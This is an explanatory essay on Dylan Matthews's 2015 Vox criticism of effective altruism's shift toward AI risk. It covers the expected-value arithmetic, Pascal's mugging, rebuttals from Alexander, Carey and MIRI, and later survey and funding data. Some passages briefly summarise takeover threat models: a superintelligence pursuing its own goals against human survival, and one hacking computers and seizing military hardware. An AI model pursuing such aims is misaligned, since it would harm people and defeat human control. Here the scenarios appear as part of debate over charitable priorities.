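# Dylan Matthews's 2015 Vox criticism of effective altruism's turn to AI risk

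## The 2015 conference and what Matthews wrote

In August 2015 the American journalist Dylan Matthews published *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* on the news site Vox. He had just attended EA Global, the main conference of the effective altruism (EA) movement, on Google's campus in California. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Matthews argued that the movement had a real record of helping the poor but was turning towards speculative worry about artificial intelligence. Effective altruists published rebuttals within days. In 2026 Matthews wrote that he had been wrong.

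### The movement in mid-2015

In *Effective Altruism*, William MacAskill describes the movement he helped found as a project of using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and then acting on the answer. This definition does not specify which problems to work on. Effective altruists call broad problems, such as global poverty or the treatment of farm animals, cause areas. They compare them by their size, how much progress extra effort could bring, and how many people are already working on them.

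Much of the movement's early work went into global health. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two former hedge-fund analysts, created GiveWell to tell donors which charities achieve most with their money. Matthews wrote in *Join Wall Street. Save the world*, an earlier article for the Washington Post, that a malaria donation can save a life while a cheque to the New York City Ballet probably cannot. In *Why Global Poverty?* (2015), a talk at the Google conference, Jeff Kaufman gave GiveWell's very rough figures of about $2,300 per life saved with bednets and about $75 per year of healthy life gained with deworming tablets. Kaufman said US government agencies would accept costs of $7.9 million to $9.4 million to prevent one death, which is 3,000 to 4,000 times the bednet figure.

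The same arithmetic led some members to "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), the Slate Star Codex blogger Scott Alexander retold a calculation by the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours. An average doctor adds about four years of healthy life a year by treating patients, while a tenth of the doctor's $150,000 salary, given to the best charities, would buy about 300. On those numbers, the donation does far more good than the medical work, and a person who could earn more in finance should consider finance.

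Other effective altruists worried about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The EA Forum's *Existential risk* entry lists asteroids, supervolcanoes, synthetic biology accidents and AI among its examples. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had brought the case about AI to a wide public with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine more intelligent than people might be able to improve its own intelligence and so far surpass them. It would then pursue its own goals, which might be incompatible with human survival. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended the book, and the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered it important. The article added that the people who saw no problem tended to work in AI.

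The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, worked on this risk full-time. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) gives its mission as developing the formal tools needed to make smarter-than-human AI systems useful and safe. Its daily work was theoretical computer science, which had little in common with distributing bednets. MIRI explained its association with effective altruism by saying that it chose problems by the same criteria as other effective altruists, looking for important work that others had neglected.

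These were small organisations. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Larger sums had only just arrived. Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, another group concerned with AI, to pass on to researchers, and the institute had distributed $7 million by the time of the EA Forum's *July Open Thread*. The Open Philanthropy Project, an offshoot of GiveWell now called Coefficient Giving, was hiring staff to lead its work on factory farming and biosecurity.

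### EA Global at Google

The conference ran from 31 July to 2 August 2015 at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View. Sister events followed in Oxford and Melbourne. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* page advertised Musk as the keynote speaker, and Kaufman later indexed the recordings in *EA Global Videos* (2015). The programme was broad. Michael Faye spoke for GiveDirectly, which transfers cash to poor households in East Africa. Nick Cooney of the Humane League, a farm animal charity, surveyed the cost per animal of efforts to end animal suffering in *Animal Advocacy III* (2015). Other sessions covered rationality, entrepreneurship, policy and biotechnology.

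Kaufman's talk illustrates how members weighed the causes against each other that weekend. He had stepped in at short notice, expecting to sit on a panel, and wrote the talk in two hours when he learned otherwise. From conversations at the event he named three main rivals to global poverty: existential risk, animal suffering and the growth of the movement. He granted that very few people worked on AI risk, which counted in its favour, but he doubted that researchers would get the feedback they needed to notice mistakes. A researcher could decide that a safe AI would need certain properties, work out which theorems would help, and win other mathematicians' praise for proving them. If the first step was mistaken, Kaufman argued, nothing would reveal it, and the work would still seem to be going well.

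The event that drew the most attention was a panel on superintelligence on 1 August. The panelists were Bostrom, who had already given a talk called "Astronomical Stakes"; Musk; Nate Soares, who had taken over MIRI that summer; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute moderated. He had announced the subject on the EA Forum, in *Effective Altruism Global SF panel on AI question*, as the relationship between effective altruism, astronomical stakes and artificial intelligence, and had invited questions from the community.

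Readers replied with practical questions, not all of them friendly. One asked whether the field lacked money or researchers, and so whether a technically able person should donate to MIRI or try to work there. Another asked whether governments should already be coordinating on AI safety, and a third asked why so few people discussed regulating, delaying or stopping AI development. A sceptic pointed out that the world's AI researchers had not produced explosive progress, and asked why a machine only as capable as all of them together would.

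### Matthews before the article

Matthews both reported on the Mountain View conference and spoke there, on a panel about the media with Nico Pitney of HuffPost and Laura Gamse of The Life You Can Save, a charity that encourages giving to the world's poor. He had already written about the movement. His Washington Post article, *Join Wall Street. Save the World*, described Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old MIT graduate who wrote software for a high-frequency trading firm so that he could give money away. It also featured Kaufman, Karnofsky and MacAskill. In April 2015, Matthews profiled the Open Philanthropy Project for Vox in *You have $8 billion* and discussed its work on reducing imprisonment.

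Effective altruists considered Matthews one of their own. Ryan Carey's early rebuttal, *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015), credited Matthews with about half of Carey's favourite journalism on effective altruism. Alexander placed him "firmly underneath the effective-altruist tent" and praised his reporting on animals.

The argument about AI was not new to him either. A year before the conference, he had interviewed Bostrom for Vox. In *Oxford professor thinks artificial intelligence will destroy us all*, Matthews (2014) gave a fair account of the reasoning that a machine could improve itself, pursue goals that people do not share, and perhaps leave no place for people. He then referred readers to the *Terminator* films to see how this would play out.

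In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews recalled being surprised in 2015 by how much of the movement cared about AI risk. He had known that some members worried about it, but still thought of effective altruists as "the bednets and cage-free commitments people". At the conference, held at Google, most of his conversations turned to AI risk. He talked with Chris Olah, who was working on AI at Google; Amanda Askell, then a doctoral student in philosophy; and Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal. He left afraid that speculation about a technology that did not exist would distract a movement that could do great good for the poorest people and the most vulnerable animals.

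### The article

Vox published the piece about 10 August, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) summarised it for the charity world on 11 August. Matthews opened with one of the organisers, Cat Lavigne, telling the audience that everyone in the room was trying to work out how to save the world. He then praised effective altruism as a powerful idea that had already saved lives. He credited GiveWell with pushing philanthropy towards evidence and away from personal whim, and effective altruists with taking the suffering of farm animals seriously without sanctimony.

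He then described a movement that was "very white, very male, and dominated by tech industry workers", whose interests increasingly reflected its members' class position. He wrote that it had begun mostly with global poverty but increasingly meant funding computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. At the risk of overgeneralising, he suggested that computer science graduates had persuaded each other that computer science was the best way to save the world. Several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

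Matthews traced that remark to a calculation. If humanity survives, the people still to be born may vastly outnumber everyone alive, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction seems to do more good than ending poverty. When he raised objections, attendees often answered that the chance of helping might be very small, but the stakes were large enough to make up for it. Matthews replied that the same logic could justify almost anything, and that nobody knew the probabilities well enough to use them. He also objected that the calculation assumes unborn people count equally with people alive now.

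Matthews also had doubts about the AI scenario, though by Carey's count they took up only a paragraph. He was unsure whether human-level AI was possible. He questioned whether intelligence alone would give a computer power over people, and whether advanced systems might remain tools instead of becoming agents with their own aims. He asked how anyone should define "friendliness" in a machine. He could think of little to do about the problem except more AI research, which he suspected might bring the catastrophe closer.

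Another of Matthews's complaints, unrelated to AI, was about "meta-charity". Effective altruists use the term for groups that raise money for other charities, advise people on careers or recruit new members, and so do good only indirectly. Matthews accepted some of this work but wrote that "ultimately you have to stop being meta". He warned of a movement "really good at expanding itself but not necessarily good at actually helping people". Ball (2021) quoted this passage with approval in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*.

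The conference programme gave Matthews some grounds for his criticism. One of the three tracks was called "The Future of EA", and there were sessions on movement development, community and running a local chapter, but only one on global poverty. However, members of any movement will talk about the movement at its conference, and the time given to a topic there is weak evidence of where donations go.

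Kaufman, a committed insider, had made nearly the same point from that stage. He thought recruitment was well worth the effort because more effective altruists would mean more money for good projects and more thought about hard questions, though one weakness was the difficulty of telling what made somebody join. He mainly objected to putting everything into growth and promising to help people later, arguing that a movement optimised for growing could not simply switch to helping. He went further than Matthews by putting a number on the balance, and tried to divide his own efforts equally between the two. The Centre for Effective Altruism, itself a meta-charity, did not address the complaint in its reply, *Effective altruism is a big tent*, by Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague. Carey's rebuttal dealt only with AI, and a commenter beneath it pointed out that Matthews had written about the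 movement as a whole. The commenter thought that meta-charity could be valuable but could also make a movement self-serving.

Matthews wrote that the movement had a "very real demographic problem" and that the resulting "intellectual blinders" helped explain its attention to AI. Some people at the conference shared part of this concern and said the movement was doing little to reach beyond its usual recruits.

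He also found effective altruists self-congratulatory. Hutchinson and her colleague conceded there was "some truth" in the charge and wrote that the movement should fix it, but they defended taking some time to reflect on what had gone well. Matthews did see signs of hope at the conference, including the Humane League, which was using the movement's principles to seek better treatment for farm animals.

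## The argument from tiny probabilities and vast numbers of future people

The "rounding error" remark that troubled Matthews depends on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives.

### Bostrom's calculation

Matthews took his numbers from Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Bostrom estimated that the future could contain 10⁵⁴ years of human life, or 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each. The estimate assumes that people will travel between solar systems and run emulations of human brains on computers. Bostrom concluded that even if the estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be worth a hundred billion times as much as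 a billion human lives.

Bostrom's sentence understates the result by a factor of ten billion. A 1% chance of 10⁵² lives is 10⁵⁰ expected lives, and a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10⁻²⁰, so the product is 10³⁰ lives. His figure, a hundred billion times a billion, is only 10²⁰. Correcting the error doesn't help a sceptic, since both figures are far larger than the present population. But it is odd that such a large error makes no difference to the argument, and this suggests that the conclusion depends very little on the inputs.

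Bostrom also gave a cautious version that leaves out space travel and brain emulation, which Thorstad quotes in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. It assumes 10¹⁶ future lives, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Here the arithmetic is correct, since 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸.

Matthews introduced new errors when he paraphrased the larger calculation. He wrote that reducing the risk by 0.00000000000000001 percent would save "100 billion more lives than" preventing the genocide of a billion people. Bostrom had written a hundred billion *times* as much, so Matthews understated the benefit by a factor of about a billion. He also dropped a zero from the percentage, making it ten times Bostrom's. Philanthropy Daily (2015) repeated the sentence on 12 August. These errors do not affect his objection, which was that nobody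 knew the probabilities.

### The wizard and the $1,000 donation

Matthews answered the attendees who reasoned this way with a story, which Ball reproduces. A wizard says humanity will soon go extinct unless somebody pays him $10 to cast a spell. A listener who thinks there is a 0.00000000000000001 percent chance that the wizard is right should pay, since the expected value is 10³² lives (Matthews's own numbers give 10³³). Philosophers call this puzzle Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of a vast payoff seems to outweigh every ordinary good.

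Matthews then considered a $1,000 donation to MIRI. It might cut the probability of AI killing everyone by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save 10³⁵ expected lives, or by only 10⁻⁶⁵, which would save almost none. He had no faith that anyone understood the risk well enough to tell which, and he thought the argument failed unless someone could.

A donor choosing between MIRI and bednets only needs to know which side of the break-even probability a gift to MIRI falls on. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* reports GiveWell's claim to have directed over $1 billion to health charities and saved an estimated 215,000 lives, or about 0.2 lives per $1,000. Kaufman's figure of $2,300 per life would roughly double this, which makes no difference at this scale. Dividing 0.2 by 10⁵² gives a break-even probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵³ for a $1,000 gift.

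| Cut in extinction risk from $1,000 | Expected lives saved, if 10⁵² are at stake |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁷ (Matthews's larger figure) | 10³⁵ |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵³ (break-even) | 0.2, the same as bednets |
| 10⁻⁶⁵ (Matthews's smaller figure) | 10⁻¹³ |

Bostrom's 1% allowance would raise the break-even point to 2 × 10⁻⁵¹, still an absurdly small number.

Being unsure which of Matthews's two figures is right does not favor bednets either. If a donor gives them even odds, the expected saving is half of 10³⁵ lives. If the donor is 99.9999% sure of the smaller figure, it is still about 10²⁹. The larger figure determines the result unless the donor can almost rule it out. Matthews therefore needed a reason to think that the true effect was below 10⁻⁵³, or a reason to distrust expected value when the numbers get this extreme. He used the wizard example to argue for distrust, but most of the replies he received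 were about the size of the probability.

This assumes that the gift does more good than harm. Matthews suspected that AI research might hasten the catastrophe, but Carey disputed this. If Matthews was right, a small net harm multiplied across the same 10⁵² lives would be an enormous expected loss.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex that the smaller figure could not be right because nothing is ever that improbable. He read the figure as 10⁻⁶⁶, but it must be 10⁻⁶⁵, since Matthews multiplied it by 10⁵² and got 10⁻¹³.

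Alexander illustrated how small such a number is with an invented chain of unlikely events. A research institute is seconds from switching on an unfriendly superintelligence when a tornado sucks the lead researcher into the air (a probability of 10⁻¹² in any second). A meteorite hits the researcher (10⁻¹⁶), who lands on a rooftop just as terrorists blow up the building (10⁻¹⁵). A stray newspaper reports that the 2016 presidential election was between Trump and Sanders (10⁻⁴) and ended in a tie (10⁻²). The researcher has a winning Powerball ticket in one pocket and had also won the lottery the week before (10⁻¹⁶ for the two wins). The probabilities multiply to 10⁻⁶⁵. Alexander said this was ten times Matthews's estimate of what a donation might do, but with the zeros counted correctly, the two numbers are equal.

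Without the tornado, the chain of events has a probability of 10⁻⁵³, which is roughly the break-even point. Someone who accepts the figure of 10⁵² lives and still prefers to spend $1,000 on bednets must think that giving it to MIRI has only about that chance of preventing extinction.

The estimate of one chance in 10,000 for a contest between Trump and Sanders was probably too low, since Trump won the presidency the following year and Sanders came second in the Democratic primaries. People are bad at guessing small probabilities, which was part of Matthews's complaint. But correcting this estimate would remove at most four of the 65 zeros.

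Alexander accepted that people have to make up numbers in such cases, but he thought the numbers still had to be believable. He returned to the 80,000 Hours comparison of doctors and donors, where the estimate of a doctor's benefit could be wrong by a factor of fifty without changing the conclusion. He thought Matthews had started with the intuition that AI charities were not much good and then added zeros until the calculation supported it. Alexander considered this fatal to effective altruism, whose members were supposed to accept that "when math tells you something weird, you at least consider trusting the math". The same habit would let anyone dismiss the case for farm animals, which Matthews cared about.

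He also gave the example of asteroids. Scientists can estimate the yearly chance that a giant asteroid will hit the Earth, and it is far above 10⁻⁶⁶. Someone who dismisses AI risk by citing a minute probability would still face the same argument about asteroids. This reply skips a step, because Matthews's figure was for the effect of a donation, not the likelihood of a disaster. The step is easy to supply, since donations can pay for telescopes and nobody would put the chance that looking for asteroids helps anywhere near as low as 10⁻⁶⁵.

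However, Alexander's rule against using probabilities like 10⁻⁶⁵ also makes it hard to justify refusing the wizard. Ten dollars' worth of bednets saves about 0.002 lives, so the wizard should get the money unless the chance that he is telling the truth is below 2 × 10⁻⁵⁵, and the rule forbids using a probability that small. Alexander agreed that Pascal's mugging was on shaky philosophical ground and wrote that the AI risk movement did not depend on it, but he gave no method for refusing. He also did not base his own giving strictly on such calculations. Less than a third of his donations went to charities working on existential risk, a limit he admitted he could not justify and called a "sanity-preserving exception".

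### Were the odds tiny at all?

Carey argued in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* that the puzzle of Pascal's mugging did not arise, because the odds were not tiny. MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky, had devised the puzzle as an unsolved problem, though Matthews credited it to Bostrom. MIRI had disowned arguments based on tiny probabilities of huge payoffs years before the conference.

MIRI confirmed this at the end of August 2015. Its staff thought an AI catastrophe was highly probable if the field continued on its course without safety work, and that such work could make it much less likely. They would have put other projects first if they had thought the risk very unlikely, and they did not want anyone to donate "just in case".

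MIRI also quoted Yudkowsky's 2013 statement, "I abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning". He distinguished a whole project's chance of success from the effect of one more dollar, which can be tiny even when a large project has a serious chance of succeeding. In his view, the reasoning becomes Pascalian only when the whole project has a tiny chance and its supporters use the size of the payoff to end the discussion. MIRI compared a donation to the monthly sum that a parent sets aside for a child's college fund, not to a series of lottery tickets. MIRI's annual budget was about $1 million, so $1,000 paid for about a thousandth of a year's work. For Matthews's smaller figure to be right, the whole year's work would have to cut the risk by only about 10⁻⁶².

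On the conference's superintelligence panel, Bostrom said that people had a "low" probability of making a difference on AI risk. According to MIRI, Matthews and several others took this to mean that the catastrophe was improbable. Bostrom explained afterwards that he had meant the chance that any one member of the audience would save the world, and compared the work to volunteering in a presidential campaign.

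Carey quoted a longer version of that comparison by Rob Wiblin, who had spoken at the conference. Wiblin put the chance that one volunteer swings a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He said he had never heard anyone reject campaigning because it combined a low probability with a high payoff. The EA Forum's entry on the puzzle, *Pascal’s mugging*, also compares work on existential risk to voting. The comparison is a good defence of acting on low probabilities, but Wiblin could base his estimate on vote totals and the number of campaigners, and MIRI had no such data. Even his lowest figure is ten billion times the larger of Matthews's two probabilities.

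Carey then went through the doubts about AI that Matthews had raised in a paragraph:

- **Is human-level AI possible?** The median AI researcher gave even odds of it arriving between 2035 and 2050, which Carey thought soon enough to worry about.
- **Would intelligence bring power?** It had given humans power over animals. A superintelligent machine could make money by trading, break into computers and take control of military hardware.
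- **Could AI remain a tool?** An extremely powerful tool would still let one person dominate everyone else.
- **What does "friendliness" mean in a machine?** MIRI's researchers had worked on this question and would probably return to it once they had made progress on the underlying mathematics.

Carey argued that someone unsure about such things should put the odds nearer 50% than 10⁻⁵⁰, and that doing otherwise mistakes deep uncertainty for deep scepticism. This is a persuasive answer to doubts about the danger, because even odds on each of the first three, treated as independent, would leave a one in eight chance that all of them resolve in favour of worry. But it does not settle how much a donation would reduce the danger.

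Commenters on Carey's post pressed that point. One said that nobody would give a $1,000 donation a 25% chance of success, and that nobody knew how low a reasonable estimate could go. Another replied that uncertainty about a probability reduces to a single probability, which people should estimate from earlier attempts to make technology safer. A third asked for evidence that anyone could change the outcome. The reply listed some theoretical results, millions of dollars from donors, the support of dozens of AI experts, and meetings with officials in Britain and Germany, but conceded that none of it yet showed a path to friendly AI.

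The first commenter also defended Matthews's reporting, saying that Matthews had attributed the argument from tiny probabilities to people at the conference, not to MIRI. The commenter had heard it there too. Matthews does seem to have reported a bad argument accurately, but he did not tell readers that MIRI, the charity he named, rejected it.

### Leaving future people out

Matthews objected to counting unborn people equally with the living. Carey replied that the argument does not require this. If each of the next dozen generations mattered only 10% as much as the present one, together they would still matter more than it does. With 10⁵² future lives at stake, even a weight of one millionth per person would make them count as much as 10⁴⁶ living people.

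Even if future people are given no weight, extinction would still kill everyone alive. As an invented example, suppose that $100 million of research reduced the chance of extinction within present lifetimes by 0.1 percentage points. The world had about 7.3 billion people in 2015, so the research would save 7.3 million expected lives, or 73 for every $1,000, compared with 0.2 for bednets. The same $100 million spent on nets would save about 20,000 people, so nets would save more lives only if the research cut the risk by less than about 0.0003 percentage points, or roughly three chances in a million.

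Nobody in 2015 had evidence that could establish the real number, and $100 million was about a century of MIRI's budget. Kaufman's worry about feedback applies fully here, because researchers might reduce the risk by 0.1 points or not at all and see no difference in their daily work. A supporter of bednets could reasonably guess that the benefit was below the threshold. But that would be an ordinary disagreement about whether a research programme works, and neither side would need to appeal to 10⁵² future people or the wizard thought experiment.

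### Fanaticism and the size of the future

The wizard is still a problem for anyone who relies on expected value alone. In the original puzzle, from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. A person can refuse Matthews's wizard by assigning the threat or promise a small enough probability, but the probability needed to refuse this mugger has more zeros after the decimal point than anyone could write.

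Yudkowsky was thinking about how to design an AI. One formal rule, Solomonoff induction, assigns a hypothesis a lower probability the longer the computer program needed to describe it. But a very short program can specify a gigantic number, so the payoff can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. A person would dismiss the mugger, but a machine that followed the rule might pay. Yudkowsky had no solution, and wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money.

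Later versions removed some of the strangeness. In the dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), the mugger claims magical powers only after getting Pascal to agree that he puts no upper limit on value and does not discount for risk or delay. The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) doesn't claim magical powers. He wants a £2 pint of beer and says he has a vaccine company that could prevent a deadly plague. Pascal gives part of the story a one in a billion chance of being true and the rest one in a million, or 10⁻¹⁵ altogether. But humanity might last another billion years with a billion people alive at a time, which is 10¹⁶ lives of a century each, so buying the pint would save ten lives in expectation.

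Karnofsky had already offered a way to resist this argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He had met people who favoured charities working against extinction because they thought "any imaginable probability of success" would make these charities the best choice. He thought they were treating a rough guess as a measurement, though he did not object to expected value as such.

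His example compared a restaurant whose three reviews averaged five stars with one whose 200 reviews averaged 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. The website BeerAdvocate handled the problem by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's overall average of 3.66. With that formula, the first restaurant scores 3.97 and the second 4.70.

Karnofsky applied the same idea to charity, using an analysis by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Suppose a donor expects from experience that actions have a value around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone then claims that an action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X. Weighting the donor's expectation and the claim by their reliability gives an adjusted value of X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01,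 so a mugger who promises more gives the donor less reason to pay.

This result depends on the error growing in proportion to the claimed effect, and on a bell-shaped prior under which enormous effects are practically impossible. A donor who believes that a few actions in history have mattered enormously would discount such claims less. Karnofsky had more confidence in the intuition than in the formula. His argument also did not rule out work on AI. In the month Matthews's article appeared, GiveWell published its own overview of the risks, and MIRI noted that Open Philanthropy had helped to fund a large programme of AI grants.

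Philosophers have since shown that every way of handling such cases has a drawback. They use "fanaticism" to mean preferring a tiny chance of a large enough good to any certain but modest one. Harris, in *Summary*, gives the example of £1,500 that could either buy mosquito nets and probably save a life, or fund a brain-simulation project that is probably physically impossible but would have vast value if it worked.

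Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of uncertain prospects must be "reckless", "timid" or "non-transitive". Suppose someone can swap a certain good for a 99.9% chance of a prize a thousand times better, which looks like a bargain. Each further swap multiplies the prize by a thousand and the chance by 0.999, so after 7,000 swaps the chance is below one in a thousand, and it keeps falling. Accepting every swap is reckless, because it gives up a sure thing for almost no chance of anything. Stopping is timid, because it means that at some point no prize, however large, makes up for a slight increase in risk. The remaining option is to call every swap an improvement but deny that the last position is better than the first. That abandons transitivity, the rule that a chain of improvements must end somewhere better than it began.

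Refusing the wizard is thus defensible, but Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, finds the consequences of refusing unacceptable. One is that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events that those choices cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. Bottomley and Williamson (2024) returned to the dispute in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, published in the journal *Ethics*.

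Thorstad instead questions how much is at stake, starting with cumulative risk. Even Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ lives requires humanity to survive for about a billion years. Preventing a catastrophe this century secures that future only if nothing destroys humanity in the ten million centuries that follow. Suppose, as another invented example, that the risk of extinction is 1% in every century. Humanity would then last about 100 centuries on average. With a billion people alive at a time, there would be about 10¹¹ future lives, a hundred thousand times fewer than Bostrom's cautious figure. A gift of $1,000 would then have to cut extinction risk by 2 × 10⁻¹² to match bednets. Matthews's larger figure of 10⁻¹⁷ would be 200,000 times too small, but the invented research programme, which cuts the risk by 10⁻⁸ for each $1,000, would still save 5,000 times as many lives in expectation as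 bednets.

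## Was AI taking over the movement, and were its supporters biased?

Matthews also claimed that AI was pushing global poverty aside within effective altruism, and that this was happening because effective altruists were mostly white, male and employed in the tech industry. Survey and funding figures can test the first claim. The second is harder to test because it concerns people's reasons for their beliefs.

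### Counting heads in 2014

Alexander answered the first claim in another post, where he attributed Matthews's impression to a figure-ground illusion. He argued that almost everyone outside the movement ignored AI risk, so a movement that merely treated it as equal to other causes seemed to focus on nothing else.

His numbers came from a 2014 survey. Of 813 people who considered themselves effective altruists, 77 had given to MIRI and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets. Respondents could support as many of ten causes as they liked, and AI risk came fifth. Alexander thought even this exaggerated the interest in AI, because websites concerned with AI had done the most to publicise the survey. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* warned that it used a convenience sample, made up of whoever could be found.

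He also estimated that the world spent less than $5 million a year on AI risk and about $50 billion on global poverty. Someone who urged a friend to give only to AI charities might have meant that AI deserved more than one ten-thousandth of the total. This probably explains some of the vehemence that bothered Matthews, but not the description of poverty as a "rounding error", which is a remark about how much the whole problem matters.

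Alexander's evidence from the conference programme was weaker. He counted about thirty events at Mountain View, of which one was explicitly about AI and two were about existential risk more generally. But he had not attended, and Matthews was complaining largely about what people said to him in conversation.

The survey ranking also depended on how the organisers divided the causes. According to *Not The Whole Picture*, 579 people chose poverty, 332 AI risk, 301 existential risk and 233 the far future. The last three overlapped heavily. The 441 people who chose at least one of them chose nearly two on average. Combined, the three causes had the support of 54% of respondents, compared with 71% for poverty. A reader who commented on *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* thought the main finding was that the movement's big causes were "roughly evenly split". Rethink Priorities, the research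 group that later ran the survey, combined the same causes in its 2018 results and found that poverty's lead shrank substantially but did not disappear.

### The trend since then

A commenter on Alexander's post objected that "taking over" describes a process. The commenter's example was that if a quarter of doctors came to believe in homeopathy, many people would say it was taking over medicine, even though most doctors still rejected it. Alexander replied that existential risk had been part of the movement from the beginning. He was willing to bet that its share was falling, because many members in 2010 had come from LessWrong, a discussion site where AI was a common worry, and the movement had since recruited more widely. He had only one year of survey data, so he could not check.

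Later surveys showed a shift towards the causes Matthews had criticised. In 2019, Rethink Priorities found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. Nearly a quarter of all respondents had thus left global poverty. Donations shifted more slowly. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at the 2018 London conference, Garfinkel (2018) still described AI as a "fairly small portion" of the movement's work.

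By the 2024 survey, AI risk had caught up with global health and poverty. Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* that 35% of respondents called AI risk a top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty. These percentages are not comparable with those from 2014, when people only ticked the causes they supported. But poverty's average rating was clearly ahead of AI risk's in 2015, and by 2024 the two were level.

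The same survey helps explain why Matthews and Alexander had such different impressions. People who described themselves as highly engaged wanted to give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, which include AI risk, and 29.6% to helping people in the near term. Less engaged respondents wanted to give 29.7% to longtermist causes and 45.8% to near-term help. Moss and Schmiess had found a similar pattern in 2020. If it already existed in 2015, a reporter at the main conference would have met unusually many people who cared about AI, while a survey that also reached less engaged people would have found more support for fighting poverty.

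### Where the money went

People can support AI risk work in a survey without giving it money, but Matthews feared that the poor would lose real help. Kaufman denied this a few days after the article appeared. He thought the AI risk advocates were mistaken, though not obviously so, and that the disagreement depended on questions such as whether creating additional people is morally important and how well researchers can make progress without feedback. But he argued in *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015) that most AI risk donors would have spent the money on themselves if they had never heard of the movement. Some people did switch from Oxfam to MIRI, he wrote, but far more began giving much larger sums to poverty charities.

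Kaufman offered no figures, and his argument works better for new donors than for a foundation dividing up a fortune. The foundation here is Good Ventures, which belongs to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and supplies most of the money for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Good Ventures spent very little on AI in 2015. A commenter on Alexander's post pointed out that Open Philanthropy had put about $1 million into AI research grants and had just given $25 million to GiveDirectly.

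According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, longtermism and existential risk received 34.3% of the movement's funding in 2022. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, gives rough figures for 2025:

| Cause | All funders (about $2 billion) | Coefficient Giving (about $1 billion) | GiveWell (about $490 million) | Everyone else (about $490 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
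| Global health | 50% | 35% | 100% | 40% |
| Global catastrophic risk | 30% | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Climate change | 5% | not listed | 0% | 20% |
| Other or unknown | 5% | 5% | 0% | 10% |

Global catastrophic risk includes pandemics as well as AI, so AI's share was smaller than the table suggests. Catastrophic risk received about 20% of the $1.2 billion total in 2024, so its funding rose from roughly $240 million to $600 million in a year. Some of this money went to technical AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its grants in that area rose from $46 million to $157 million. The latter figure is more than thirty times what Alexander thought the whole world was spending on AI risk in 2015.

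*Historical EA funding data* (2025) at first reported that AI funding was growing at the expense of global health. The analyst withdrew some of the conclusions after readers supplied missing grants, and the corrected data showed GiveWell's funding holding steady while the movement's total grew. One reader noted that Open Philanthropy was sending GiveWell far less than before. Other donors more than made up the difference, and GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* records $616 million raised that year, 49% more than in 2024. Cuts to government aid may have prompted some of these gifts.

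Coefficient Giving had planned to give $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, which GiveWell described as a little over 10% of the funder's giving for the year. In July, Coefficient Giving raised the sum to $1 billion. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) forecasts total grants of around $1 billion for the year, up from $418 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving also joined GiveWell in a $276 million grant for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the largest in its history.

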